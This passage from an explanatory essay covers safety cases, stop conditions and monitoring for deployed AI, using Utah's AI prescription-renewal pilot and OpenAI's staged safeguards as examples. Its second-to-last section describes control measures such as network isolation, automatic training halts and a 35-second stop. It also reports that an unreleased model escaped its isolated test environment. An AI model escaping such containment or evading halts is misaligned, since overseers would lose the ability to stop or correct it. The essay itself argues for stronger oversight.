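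An independent reviewer then challenges each step. If the doctors never saw the patients' blood tests, they could have missed the same dangers as the system, and 3,000 clean reviews would provide very little evidence about those dangers. The system's score would not change, but the reviewer would know how little it supports. The clinic would have to collect better evidence or make a narrower claim, perhaps by excluding drugs that require blood tests.

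AI developers have begun to adopt the idea for their own research. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any training run that uses reinforcement learning on a frontier model. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star." It acknowledges that they are difficult to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings complexity that nobody designed.

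OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, divides the work into research, use by the company's own staff, and release to customers. During research, the company keeps models in isolated environments. It tests and monitors them closely when staff use them, and adds protection against misuse when it releases them to the public. As in Utah, the safeguards change from stage to stage, but OpenAI sets them for its own models.

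Critics of safety cases object that a developer can build a persuasive one for a decision it has already made. A company that has spent heavily on a model will look for evidence that it is safe, and a long document full of favorable evidence can be more misleading than a single test score. This happened with the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006, one caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed serious dangers. The people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years.

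The objection is strong, but it applies just as much to any other way of presenting evidence, since a company can also choose favorable benchmarks. A safety case at least states its assumptions, so a critic can challenge them. For that to work, the critic needs access to the system, enough time, and no stake in the answer. The developer should also have to state its claim and pass marks before testing begins. If it can revise the claim afterward to fit the results, the case will always succeed.

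### When should the system stop?

Approval should come with conditions for withdrawing it. Some events should stop a system the first time they happen. In a clinic, these would include a death or serious injury that the system probably caused, and any action that its safeguards should have made impossible, such as renewing a controlled drug.

Other problems show up only as a change in a rate, so the clinic needs a limit that separates deterioration from chance variation. Suppose doctors review 1,000 renewals a month and normally find two with a safety problem. If the clinic stops the system whenever they find six or more, chance alone will stop it in about 1.7% of months, or roughly once every five years. If the true rate triples to six per 1,000, this rule has a 55% chance of stopping the system in the first month. A limit of five would detect the deterioration more often but cause about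 three times as many false alarms. A clinic could reasonably prefer the lower limit if its doctors can take over the renewals for a few days.

The supervisors need monitoring too. If doctors start to overrule the system less often, the system may have improved, or the doctors may have stopped paying attention. The clinic can find out by occasionally planting a wrong recommendation and checking whether the doctor rejects it, as long as it stops any planted renewal from reaching the pharmacy. Airports test security staff in a similar way, by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-rays they examine. If doctors catch a smaller share of the planted errors than was assumed when the system was approved, the clinic should restore closer supervision, even if no patient has been harmed.

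These measures are useful only if they reach someone who can act on them and has no reason to ignore them. In Utah, Doctronic sends the state's AI office a monthly report on agreement rates, complaints and any harm to patients that the company knows about. Either side can end the agreement at any time for any reason, but the agreement sets no error rate at which the state must end it. Perrone describes the board that oversees the program as five AI specialists, none of them a doctor.

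The company may also never learn of some injuries. A patient who bleeds after an unsuitable renewal may go to a hospital where nobody knows that an AI system was involved. The agreement exempts the system from telehealth providers' usual duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients, although the company promises to log each decision the system makes. Pharmacists are useful independent monitors because they can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a doctor. Hospitals would need the same information to help monitor the system.

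Money and legal duties also affect how quickly a company reacts, since a company that expects to pay little for an injury has less reason to stop early. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) explains that the state agreed not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to its contract. According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, said in JAMA Health Forum that the contract is unclear about the company's accountability if its errors injure patients. The agreement preserves patients' right to sue, but according to Jaiswal and colleagues, the company's terms of service cap damages and send disputes to individual arbitration.

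A fast-acting system may do damage before anyone reads a report, so some halts have to be automatic. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's November statement, describes one such arrangement. OpenAI now trains its models without an internet connection, and the job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet anyway. When someone orders a halt, the model's output must stop within 35 seconds, but an agent working at computer speed could still send a great many messages in that time.

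Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused training in August after an unreleased model escaped its isolated test environment. The escape caused limited damage, so the company could study it and improve its defenses. Utah's pilot also depends on errors causing only limited damage. A bad renewal can seriously harm a patient, but it doesn't harm everyone else, and the state can stop the program before the error spreads.

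Learning from use is unacceptable when the first failure could be a catastrophe, and it is also unlikely to work. Suppose a system has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster on each use. A first stage of 250 uses has a 97.5% chance of passing without incident, and everyone involved will feel reassured. If the operator then expands to 100,000 uses, a disaster is almost certain.

For a system like this, the operator has to limit the possible damage before the first use. A chemical plant could let an AI system recommend valve settings but keep a separate, simple device that shuts the plant down when the pressure gets too high. Where no such limit is possible, as with a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, the developer has to apply danger thresholds and safeguards before release. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, so monthly reports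 and halt orders can't undo the release.
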